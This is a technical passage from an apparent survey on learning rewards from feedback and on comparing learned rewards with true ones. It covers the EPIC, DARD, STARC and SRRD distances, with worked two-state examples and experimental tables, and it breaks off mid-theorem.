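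For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues give a second algorithm that fits the dynamics and the reward together from the start. It needs fewer answers than the interface when the reward is complex, but its bound on the number of answers also grows with the complexity of the dynamics. Asking people to rank K trajectories at once could reduce the number of questions by a factor of about K. But this assumes that a person ranking several copies of the same two trajectories judges each pair independently, which Wang and colleagues consider improbable.

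Both methods require a known curve with a slope above zero. If the learner doesn't know the curve, or people never make mistakes, the learner may be unable to identify the best policy however many answers it gets, for the reasons given in the section on comparisons.

### One label for a whole episode

Sometimes the learner gets a single number at the end of each episode, such as a final score, and has to work out which steps contributed to it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in environments that may have too many states to list.

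Their bound depends on coverability, C_cov, which measures how much of the environment policies can reach. It is the smallest number C for which some fixed distribution at each step gives every state-action pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it. In an environment with S states and A actions, C_cov is at most SA, because the uniform distribution gives every pair probability 1/(SA) and no policy gives a pair probability above 1.

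The learner picks a reward and a Q-function together, favoring pairs that predict a high return, fit the recorded scores and satisfy the Bellman equations. It then follows the resulting policy for the first h steps of an episode and a fixed reference policy for the rest, and repeats this for every h. Because the chosen pair predicts a high return, the learner either does well or collects data showing that the prediction was wrong.

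If the total return lies between 0 and 1, the learner needs about C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs when it receives every reward. The bound assumes that the candidates include the true reward and Q⋆, and that a further set of functions can represent the result of any Bellman update. The same rate holds, up to constants that depend on β, when people compare each new trajectory with one from the reference policy.

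A simpler approach is to fit one reward to the scores and explore using it. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail however long the learner continues, because a wrong reward can keep sending the agent to places where the mistake doesn't show in the scores. Wang and colleagues' interface avoids this failure because it never relies on a single fitted reward while other candidates still differ from it.

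In some environments, learning from a score at the end takes far more episodes than learning from a reward at every step. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step environments with known transitions and a reward with d unknown parameters. A learner that observes both rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, but one that observes only their sum needs exponentially many in d. The second problem is as hard as finding one particular direction in d dimensions when almost every guess gets the same score. This is consistent with the bound above, because coverability can be very large when there are many possible actions.

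### Learning from a fixed record

An offline learner has only a record of past trajectories and can't try anything new. Whether it can succeed depends on coverage, meaning how often the record contains what a good policy would do. There are two ways to measure coverage.

State-action concentrability, C_sa, is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of the new policy's probability of being in that state and taking that action to the same probability under the policy that produced the record. Trajectory concentrability is the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories. Suppose the record comes from an agent in the two-state example that starts in state 1, with p = 1, and chooses actions by tossing a coin. The best policy moves once and then stays. At each step from the second on, the coin-tossing agent has a 1/4 chance of being in state 2 and choosing to stay, while the best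 policy always does so, so C_sa is 4. The coin-tossing agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the best 10-step trajectory, so trajectory concentrability is 1,024 for 10 steps, and it rises to over a billion for 30.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the first kind of coverage is enough for learning from total returns, without the second. This holds even though a learned reward can be wrong at every step and still give the right total on the recorded trajectories. The errors cancel on those trajectories but may not cancel under a new policy. The paper shows that the mean squared error of the learned totals under the new policy is at most about H³C_sa times their mean squared error on the recorded trajectories.

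The proof relies on the Markov property, which means the route to a state doesn't affect what happens next. If the error accumulated on the way to a state varied a lot between routes, later errors could not cancel it every time, and some totals would be visibly wrong. The accumulated error is therefore almost the same for every route to a commonly visited state. Such an error behaves like potential shaping, so the learned reward can be wrong at many steps and still rank policies correctly, as long as the totals are right. The bound improves here because the learner needs only one reward in the right class.

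When returns are between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues' method needs about H³C_sa/ε² recorded trajectories, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. The basic version requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose. A version that assumes the worst about poorly covered behaviour requires good coverage of only the best policy.

For preferences, when β is 1, the error bound has an extra factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is 7.4 for V = 1 but about 110,000 for V = 5, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model, in which almost every comparison of two trajectories with very different returns gives the same answer. They prove a similar bound for DPO in environments with deterministic transitions. That bound gives no advantage when a language model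 writes one token at a time, because each state then contains the whole text so far, which makes the two kinds of coverage the same.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) find exactly how the number of trajectories needed depends on the episode length H. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their method needs about H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories, and C_sa only has to be small for the best policy. They prove that no method can do better than H⁴/ε² in general. When rewards are observed at every step, the lower limit is H³/ε². Preferences between trajectories give the same dependence on H and C_sa, with further constants from the comparison model.

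The hard case behind the new limit is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty comes from the labels rather than from exploration or the dynamics. A label only has to be right on average, and may, for example, always be either 0 or H. With such noise, the learner can estimate each action's effect only to within about H/√n, and the H errors add up to about H²/√n. If each label were the exact sum of the rewards, H + 1 well-chosen trajectories would be enough to determine everything that matters in this chain.

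These results measure ε on different scales. The table expresses it as a fraction of the largest possible return.

| Learner | Feedback | Episodes or trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, small environment | Comparisons of single steps | HSA/ε², plus S²A²/(α²ε²) answers |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Comparisons from an imperfect rater | S²AH/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues | One score per episode | C_cov·d·H³/ε² |
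| Jia and colleagues, offline | One score per trajectory | H³C_sa/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, offline | One score per trajectory | H²C_sa/ε² |

On this scale, Ren and Xie improve on the earlier offline result by a factor of H. Their lower bound is on the regret of the final policy, not the accuracy of the reward, so it holds even if the learner uses an equivalent reward or none at all. Learning only a class of equivalent rewards therefore can't lower the bound.

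All of this assumes that the return is a sum. Many records show only whether a task succeeded, and some tasks succeed only if every step does. Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may then need a number of trajectories that doubles with every additional step, even when transitions are deterministic and C_sa is at most 2. Suppose each of H steps has one right action out of two, and the recorded agent chose at random. On average, only one trajectory in 2^H succeeds, and the record doesn't show which steps failed in the others. For H = 20, their bound requires at least 262,144 trajectories to bring the average loss below one eighth. If the record also showed which steps had succeeded, a few trajectories would usually be enough to identify every right action.

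Some learners can go back to a step in a trajectory and try different continuations, which lets them estimate the advantage of each action under some policy μ and use it as a per-step reward. Jia and colleagues prove that training on the advantages of any policy leads to an optimal policy in the same environment, while training on Q-values can lead to a suboptimal one. In the two-state example, suppose μ always stays. Its advantages are 10 for moving from state 1, −10 for moving from state 2, and 0 for staying. An agent trained on these rewards moves to state 2 and stays there, which is optimal.

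### The set of feasible rewards

Demonstrations lead to a slightly different problem. A reward is feasible if it makes the expert's policy optimal, and a learner can try to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one. For an expert who always acts optimally and rewards of the form R(s, a), the set consists of all functions

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − C(s, a)

Here V can be any function of the state. C is zero for the actions the expert takes, and zero or more for all others. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal for it.

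To estimate the set, the learner replaces the true next-state probabilities with observed frequencies, and the expert's policy with observed actions. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one demonstration there is enough to learn that action. Estimating the next-state probabilities takes much more data. An error of ε_T in these probabilities changes R(s, a) by up to γε_T/2 times the range of V.

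In the two-state example, suppose move succeeds in 15 of 20 tries, so the learner estimates p at 0.75. The true p is 0.7. The expert moves from state 1 and stays in state 2. The learner picks V(1) = 0 and V(2) = 10, with C = 0.05 for staying in state 1 and a large C for moving out of state 2. The formula gives rewards of −6.75 for moving from state 1, −0.05 for staying there, and 1 for staying in state 2.

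If p were 0.75, moving from state 1 would be worth 0 and staying there forever would be worth −0.5, so the agent would imitate the expert. With the true p, moving is worth −0.62, so an agent that trains on this reward in the real environment stays in state 1. It earns nothing under the original reward, when it could have earned 9.6. The learner could have avoided this by choosing a reward with a larger C for the wrong action. It could also have planned with its own estimate of p, under which the expert's policy is optimal for this reward, but that would only have copied the expert.

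Estimating the whole feasible set can take more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the learner samples the same transitions in both. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward fixes a single optimal value function, so the learner only needs to estimate the average value of the next state. After n samples, the error of that estimate is at most about 1/(2√n) times the range of values, however many states there are. An estimate of the feasible set has to work for every possible value function, including one that is high exactly where the learner has overestimated the probabilities. The bound on the average error then grows to √(S − 1)/(2√n) times the range, where S is the number of states. The two bounds are equal with two states, but with 100 states, reaching the same bound takes 99 times as many samples of each action in each state.

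Lindner and colleagues prove that their exploration method, which needs no simulator, has the same worst-case sample complexity as methods that can sample any state at will.

If the expert is entropy-regularised, a learner that needs only one reward, for use in the same environment, can use the log-policy as that reward and avoid the extra samples. Those samples let a learner choose among the other feasible rewards, such as one that depends only on the state.

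## How can a learned reward be compared with the true one?

A reward estimated from limited data may not be good enough to train an agent on. Checking this is easy in a benchmark, because the designers wrote the true reward and the estimate can be compared with it. Elsewhere, nobody can write down the true reward, so the estimate has to be compared with a substitute, such as a reward fitted to a much larger set of human data.

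### Why not just watch the agent?

The usual test, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train an agent on the learned reward and see how it behaves. A good reward can fail this test if the agent behaves badly only because its training went wrong. The test can also miss a bad reward. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, the reward that ranks C above B passes as long as the agent can reach A.

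The same paper gives a similar example in a small grid world with two rewards, called Path and Cliff. When every step goes where the agent intends, the best route is the same under both rewards, so rollouts can't distinguish them. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under Cliff moves away from the edge, even though this incurs a small penalty.

Comparing two rewards number by number requires no training, but the result does not show whether they lead to the same behavior. In the two-state example, with all eight transitions weighted equally, the root-mean-square difference between the original reward and its shaped version is 3.4, although the two have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. The backwards reward, which gives 1 for arriving in state 1, makes the agent do the opposite of what people want, yet it differs from the original by only 1 on the same measure.

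### Building the EPIC distance

A useful distance should be zero for equivalent rewards, meaning those that differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues construct such a distance, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes the shaping, then the scale.

To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward with a canonical form, a single representative that all shaped versions of the reward share. Choose a distribution over states and one over actions. Let m(s) be the average of R(s, A, S') when the action A and the next state S' are drawn independently from these distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over states. The canonical form is

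C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

The terms with m are a shaping term plus a constant, so C(R) is equivalent to R. Shaping R with a potential Φ whose average is Φ̄ changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s) and m̄ by γΦ̄ − Φ̄. The last three terms of the formula therefore change by Φ(s) − γΦ(s') in total, which cancels the γΦ(s') − Φ(s) that shaping added to the reward. The formula does not use the dynamics T, because S' is drawn from all states, whether or not the agent could reach them.

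In the two-state example with uniform distributions, the original reward has m = 0.5 in both states, so its canonical form is the reward minus 0.5. The shaped reward has m(1) = 2.75, m(2) = −2.25 and m̄ = 0.25. Its canonical form for the transition from state 1 to state 2 is 5.5 − 2.025 − 2.75 − 0.225 = 0.5.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
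| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To remove the scale, EPIC draws transitions from a coverage distribution D and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms. Correlation ignores positive scaling and constant shifts. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the canonical forms:

D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 when the canonical forms are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. In the example, the shaped reward is therefore at distance 0 from the original and the backwards reward is at distance 1, so the two are ranked in the right order.

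EPIC treats S'-redistribution differently, because its definition doesn't include the transition probabilities that determine which averages matter. At p = 0.8, the earlier reward of −11 for a successful move from state 1 and 48 for a failed one gives every policy the same Q-values as the original reward. But its canonical form is −24.55 for the successful move and 42.55 for the failed one, while the original's is 0.5 and −0.5. Over all eight transitions, the correlation between the canonical forms is −0.61 and the EPIC distance is 0.90. Drawing the next states in D from the actual dynamics at p = 0.8 lowers the distance only to 0.87.

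This large distance reflects a real risk. If p rose to 1, moving from state 1 would always incur a penalty of 11. An agent trained on the altered reward would then stay in state 1 forever and earn nothing under the original reward, when it could have earned 10.

EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but two different rewards can be at distance zero. The triangle inequality helps when the true reward can be queried only a limited number of times. A benchmark's designers can use those queries to fit a proxy within ε of the true reward. Any learned reward is then at most ε further from the true reward than from the proxy. When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models trained with different methods or data. They consider a large group of similar rewards more likely to be correct, since several methods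 arrived at it, though methods that share a false assumption could also agree.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret (Theorem 4.9). Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the learned one, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. An agent that follows an optimal policy for R_B loses at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

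compared with an optimal policy for R_A. Here ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy produces that transition at any given time step.

K expresses the coverage condition. If D gives probability zero to a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee. A uniform D satisfies the condition with K at most |S|²|A|, whatever the dynamics are. One distance, computed without T, therefore bounds the regret in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, which makes the theorem useful when T is unknown.

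The bound is loose. In the two-state example, K is 8. Taking ‖R_A‖₂ as the root-mean-square reward gives 0.71, which makes the bound about 900 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.011. A narrower D that still covers what the optimal policies do would give a smaller K, but choosing one requires knowing roughly what those policies are. For continuous states and actions, a version of the theorem replaces K with a measure of how far D is from the policies' own transitions, and assumes that the rewards vary smoothly.

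The bound is only an upper bound, so a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large loss. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can imply this for all environments. For example, if an environment sends the agent to a random state whatever it does, and the reward depends only on the states visited, then every policy earns the same reward on average. Optimizing the opposite of the true reward would cause no loss there.

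The comparison also depends on the distributions that define the canonical form. An error in one transition's reward spreads through the averages m in proportion to how likely that transition is under those distributions, so broad distributions keep the effect of any single error on the averages small.

### The maze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well an agent will do. The experiment is now several years old, and its reward models were small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. In a simulated task called PointMaze, an agent has to get around a wall to a goal. They trained reward models in four ways:

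- regression on the true reward of each transition;
- comparisons between short trajectories of five steps;
- adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) with a reward that depends only on the state;
- the same method with a reward that depends on the state and the action.

The researchers generated all the labels and comparisons from the true reward and took the demonstrations for AIRL from an agent trained on it, so no people took part. They computed each model's EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from three sources: a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. Then they trained new agents on each model, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had been moved so that a policy from the original maze runs into it.

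| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
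| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances produced good agents in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. The distances came from the original maze alone, so they also predicted which rewards would produce good agents after the wall moved. The four models ranked in the same order for all three sources of transitions. Evidence from only four models is limited, although the distance also tracked regret closely during each model's training.

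The AIRL results show that the rollout method can be misleading. In the original maze, the policies that AIRL had trained alongside its rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward, so someone watching them would have concluded that the rewards were fine. But new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards did badly, because they tried transitions that the original policies had stopped making. In the changed maze, the comparison model's agent did better than the one trained on the true reward, which can only be due to luck or difficulty in training.

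The researchers designed a reward called Mirage so that its EPIC distance from the true reward would be misleadingly small. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it gives more reward than the goal does. That state is on the far side of the wall from the agent's start, so a random policy rarely finds it, and an expert heads for the goal instead. When EPIC is computed on transitions from either policy alone, Mirage is closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards are, yet an agent trained on it fails completely. EPIC detects the problem only with transitions from a mixture of the two policies, because the expert's steps take the agent past the wall and the random steps take it away from the usual path.

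Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box has this weakness, because it can only evaluate the reward on the transitions it samples. This matters for a learner in an unknown environment, whose early data may come mostly from random behaviour. A reward that looks nearly perfect on that data could still have a Mirage in a region the learner hasn't reached.

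They also compared EPIC with two other distances. Episode return correlation (ERC) correlates the returns of whole episodes, which fails when starting states vary, because shaping changes the returns by a different amount for each start. The nearest point in equivalence class method (NPEC) uses gradient descent to search for the shaped and scaled version of one reward that is closest to the other. In a task where an agent moves along a line, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 with ERC and 0.58 with NPEC, but below 0.001 with EPIC. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while NPEC took over eight hours. Training agents on the rewards would have taken about four hours.

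### Rewards on impossible transitions

To compute m(s), EPIC evaluates the learned reward on transitions from s to any other state, however far away. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022) object that the learned reward is not meaningful for many of these transitions. A home robot never teleports across a room, so its training data doesn't determine the reward for doing so, and the network's output there is arbitrary. These arbitrary values enter the canonical form of every transition.

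Their alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It uses a model of the environment, which may itself be learned, to choose the transitions for the averages. Let S' be a state that can follow s, and S'' a state that can follow s', after actions chosen to cover the whole range. The new form is

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Shaping cancels here too. The second term removes Φ(s'), the third removes Φ(s), and the last removes the potentials of S' and S'' that the second and third introduce. Only the last term can involve impossible transitions, because S'' follows s' and may not be reachable from S'. But both states are usually close to the agent's earlier position, so the jumps are small. The distance is again the Pearson distance between the resulting rewards.

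Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. As a check, they hand-built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on this reward did as well as any. Measured on transitions from a random policy, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 in Bouncing Balls and 0.53 in Reacher, while its DARD distance was 0 in both.

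The learned rewards showed the same problem. The results below again use transitions from a random policy. The regression model learned a shaped version of the true reward, and the comparison model learned from synthetic preferences.

| Task and reward | DARD | DARD, learned dynamics | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
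| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two models in the wrong order. To confirm the cause, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on the same kind of impossible transitions that EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance fell to 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher. The ordinary regression models had therefore scored poorly under EPIC because they had not been trained on such transitions.

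The size of the effect in Bouncing Balls is partly due to the design, since Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the reward model an input that behaves badly on impossible transitions. In Reacher, DARD distances of 0.050 and 0.064 separate an agent that succeeds from one that mostly fails, so the ranking is informative, but the distance alone would not show whether an agent would succeed.

The results with learned dynamics matter most for a learner that starts without T. They were nearly as good as those with the simulator, except on expert transitions in Reacher, where errors in the learned dynamics made the rewards look more alike than they were. DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as in a task with short time steps and a reward for being close to the goal. The differences it measures are then so small that noise in the reward model obscures them.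 It also assumes that the dynamics will change little after the comparison.

### Using the dynamics in full

DARD uses the dynamics only to choose which transitions to look at. It still compares rewards one transition at a time, so it does not recognise S'-redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further and define a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. A STARC distance (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison) takes three steps:

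1. Replace each reward with a canonical form that removes both potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide the canonical form by a norm, a measure of its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For step 1 they suggest choosing any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and computing

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S')]

where S' follows the true dynamics T. They call this value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. By the Bellman equations it is simply the advantage Aπ(s, a). Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, and the expectation averages out any redistribution.

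In the two-state example at p = 0.8, with π acting at random, the canonical form is 0.49 for moving from state 1 and for staying in state 2, and −0.49 for the other two choices. The original reward, the shaped one and the one with −11 and 48 all have this canonical form, so the STARC distance between any two of them is 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d limits regret from above. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of π under the true reward R₁. If the learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

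J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and U is a constant for the environment. If the two standardised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, an agent that switches from π₁ to π₂ can lose at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on the standardised scale, for the same reason as with the reward error in the simulation lemma. The rest of the proof converts this back to the original scale.

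They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant L, so for any two rewards, some pair of policies has a loss at least this large. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors. A STARC distance is defined for one environment and changes with it, so the lower bound is consistent with the remark by Gleave and colleagues that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments.

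Both bounds have a geometric explanation. Once the dynamics are fixed, a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy makes each transition. Only the reward's direction within the space of weights that policies can achieve then matters. In the two-state example, these directions form the circle described earlier. Up to constant factors, the STARC distance between two rewards behaves like the angle between their directions.

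The paper also criticizes the older distances. EPIC's bound multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward, which can be huge even when policies differ little in return. For example, at p = 0.8 the reward with −11 and 48 gives every policy the same return as the original, but its root-mean-square value is about 25 times as large, and EPIC's bound grows by that factor. Skalse and colleagues argue for comparing a loss with the range of returns that policies can achieve.

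They also show that EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to rewards that rank all policies alike under all dynamics. For example, one of Skalse and Abate's two rewards gives 1 for a failed move and 0.5 for a successful one, and the other swaps these values. With γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between the two is 0.36. Some of EPIC's theory also requires the same distributions for the canonical form and the coverage distribution D, but people don't use EPIC this way when they take D from an agent's trajectories.

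Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD. DARD's last term can still depend on impossible transitions, and the transformed reward may not be equivalent to the original. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring, where every action leads to the next state. Two rewards are zero on the possible transitions and differ only on impossible ones, so every policy has zero return under both, but their DARD distance is above zero.

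### How well do the bounds work in practice?

Skalse and colleagues tested how closely 223 measures tracked the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same kind of norm. Another norm raised the STARC distance's correlation to 0.873, while a poorly matched pair of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

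The distance was hard to estimate in Reacher, a larger task. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. This order is right, but sampling noise always pushes the estimate upward, so someone who saw only the 0.90 would wrongly reject the shaped copy.

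A STARC distance also sets a demanding standard, because it covers every pair of policies, including bad ones. With p = 1 in the two-state example, and the distance halved so that it runs from 0 to 1 like EPIC's, the reward with −11 and 48 is 0.68 from the original. The reward with penalties of 0.1 and 20 for the two mistakes is 0.67 from it. An agent that fully optimises the reward with penalties loses nothing, while one that fully optimises the other stays in state 1 and loses everything it could have earned from there. A distance near zero is reassuring, but one cannot tell from these two distances which reward is safe. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

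The other drawback is the dependence on T. They don't regard it as a serious limitation, since VAL needs only samples from the dynamics and the value function of a fixed policy, both of which an agent can get by acting. If the environment is new, the agent can take the samples there. They also describe variants that don't use T, with weaker guarantees. But their argument assumes that someone can sample from the environment where the agent will be used, which a learner can't do if it hasn't yet reached most of the states. In a large environment without a simulator, the learner may also see only one next state for each state and action, so it would need a fitted model to estimate the average over next states.

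### Two right answers

The EPIC distance between the original reward and the one with −11 and 48 is 0.90, while the STARC distance is 0 when p = 0.8. The STARC distance is appropriate if the reward will be used only where p = 0.8, and the EPIC distance is appropriate if p might change.

| What the person knows | Distance that fits | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about T, or T may change | EPIC | 0.90 |
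| p = 0.8, now and in use | STARC at p = 0.8 | 0 |
| The agent will be used where p = 1 | STARC at p = 1 | 0.68 |

Training on the altered reward does no harm if p is known to be 0.8 and to stay there, but someone who doesn't know p has to allow for environments in which the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour. The choice of distance therefore depends on whether the dynamics are known, as does the choice of which rewards to treat as equivalent. A learner that is still exploring knows the dynamics only partly, since it may have a good estimate of p in the states it visits often and none elsewhere. It could compute a STARC distance for several values of p that fit its data and use the largest distance, although this would still miss a change in the dynamics after training.

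### Comparing rewards from scattered data

All of these methods need the reward on many transitions, but sometimes only a record of some transitions and their rewards is available. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10-by-10 grid. Its 100 states form 10,000 possible pairs of start and end states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 different transitions. EPIC's averages are then missing most of their terms.

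Missing transitions can have a large effect on EPIC's results. In a test with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues used EPIC to compute the canonical form of one transition 1,000 times, with different random shaping potentials each time. The result should not vary, and its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, but it rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

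Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), builds each average from states that follow one another in the data:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are the non-terminal states that follow s' and s, respectively. S₃ are all the states from which recorded transitions start, and S₄ are the states that follow them. S₅ are the states that follow S₁, and S₆ are those that follow S₂. The first line of terms resembles EPIC and DARD but leaves behind the potentials of S₁ to S₄, which the four extra terms cancel. Only the last two terms use transitions that may not have been recorded, and the record contains at least some of these.

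Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error that missing transitions cause. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward, the relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions that are possible under the dynamics. It also defines relative error by dividing by the number of terms in each method's formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD and EPIC. Without that division, SRRD and DARD have the same bound, so the theorem is weak evidence that SRRD is better than DARD.

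The experiments are more convincing. On 20-by-20 grids, the researchers sampled two rewards that differed only by shaping, so the distance between them should be zero. The distance measured by SRRD approached zero with less data than the other methods needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered under 10 per cent of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than correlating the rewards directly, without converting them to a canonical form.

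In another experiment, they used the distances to identify agents. A program took a reward computed from an unknown agent's trajectories and predicted the agent by finding the most similar rewards among labelled ones. They tested four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. For game scores in StarCraft II, SRRD's accuracy was 76.5 per cent, compared with 67.4 for EPIC and 69.5 for DARD. For rewards from AIRL on the hospital records, it was 63.3 per cent, compared with 60.7 for EPIC and 57.6 for DARD.

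Recognising an agent is a different task from predicting whether a new agent will do well on a reward, so these accuracies don't replace a test like the one in PointMaze. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because it requires computing value functions, which takes much of the effort that direct comparison is meant to save.

### Reward models for language models

Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that future work develop distances between language models' rewards that treat criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning separately. The basic idea carries over easily to a reward model that scores whole responses. Subtracting the average score for each prompt removes the constant that comparisons within a prompt cannot determine.

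In the earlier example of two prompts, the true rewards were 10 and 9 for the responses to one prompt and 1 and 0 for the other, while DPO's scores were 0.38 and −0.62 for both. The correlation across all four responses is only 0.11, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.67. After subtracting each prompt's average, the true rewards and DPO's scores both become 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, and the distance is 0.

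Coverage is harder to arrange, because the comparison uses a chosen set of responses and a model trained on the reward may learn to write quite different ones. A reward model that overrates some rare style of answer would look accurate on ordinary text, as Mirage did on ordinary paths through the maze. Including responses from models already trained on the reward would help, since these are likely to contain whatever it overrates.

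## Does a learned reward still work when the dynamics change?

People often learn a reward under one set of dynamics and use it under another. A simulator may differ slightly from the real robot, someone may repair a door that used to stick, or the learner's estimate of the dynamics may have been slightly wrong. Copying the expert's actions can fail in these cases. A common argument for learning a reward instead is that an agent can use it to plan again whenever the dynamics change.

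The earlier reward of −11 for a successful move from state 1 and 48 for a failed one can fail when the dynamics change. It is as good as the original reward when move succeeds with probability p = 0.8. But if move always succeeds, moving from state 1 is worth −11 + 9 = −2, so the agent stays there.

A much smaller change is enough, because this reward leads to good behaviour only for p between about 0.78 and 0.96. Under this reward, the plan of moving to state 2 and staying there has value (48 − 50p)/(0.1 + 0.9p) from state 1, which is negative when p is above 0.96. If p drops just below 0.78, failing in state 1 becomes so rewarding that the agent leaves state 2 to go back and fail again. It then moves at every step and gets about half the true return it could have had.

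### Why the data allow such rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen under almost any change in the dynamics (Theorem 4.2). Take any true reward R₁, any old dynamics T₁, any new dynamics T₂ and any function L(s, a). Then there is a reward R₂ with two properties:

- R₂ differs from R₁ only by S'-redistribution under T₁, so each action still has the same average reward there.
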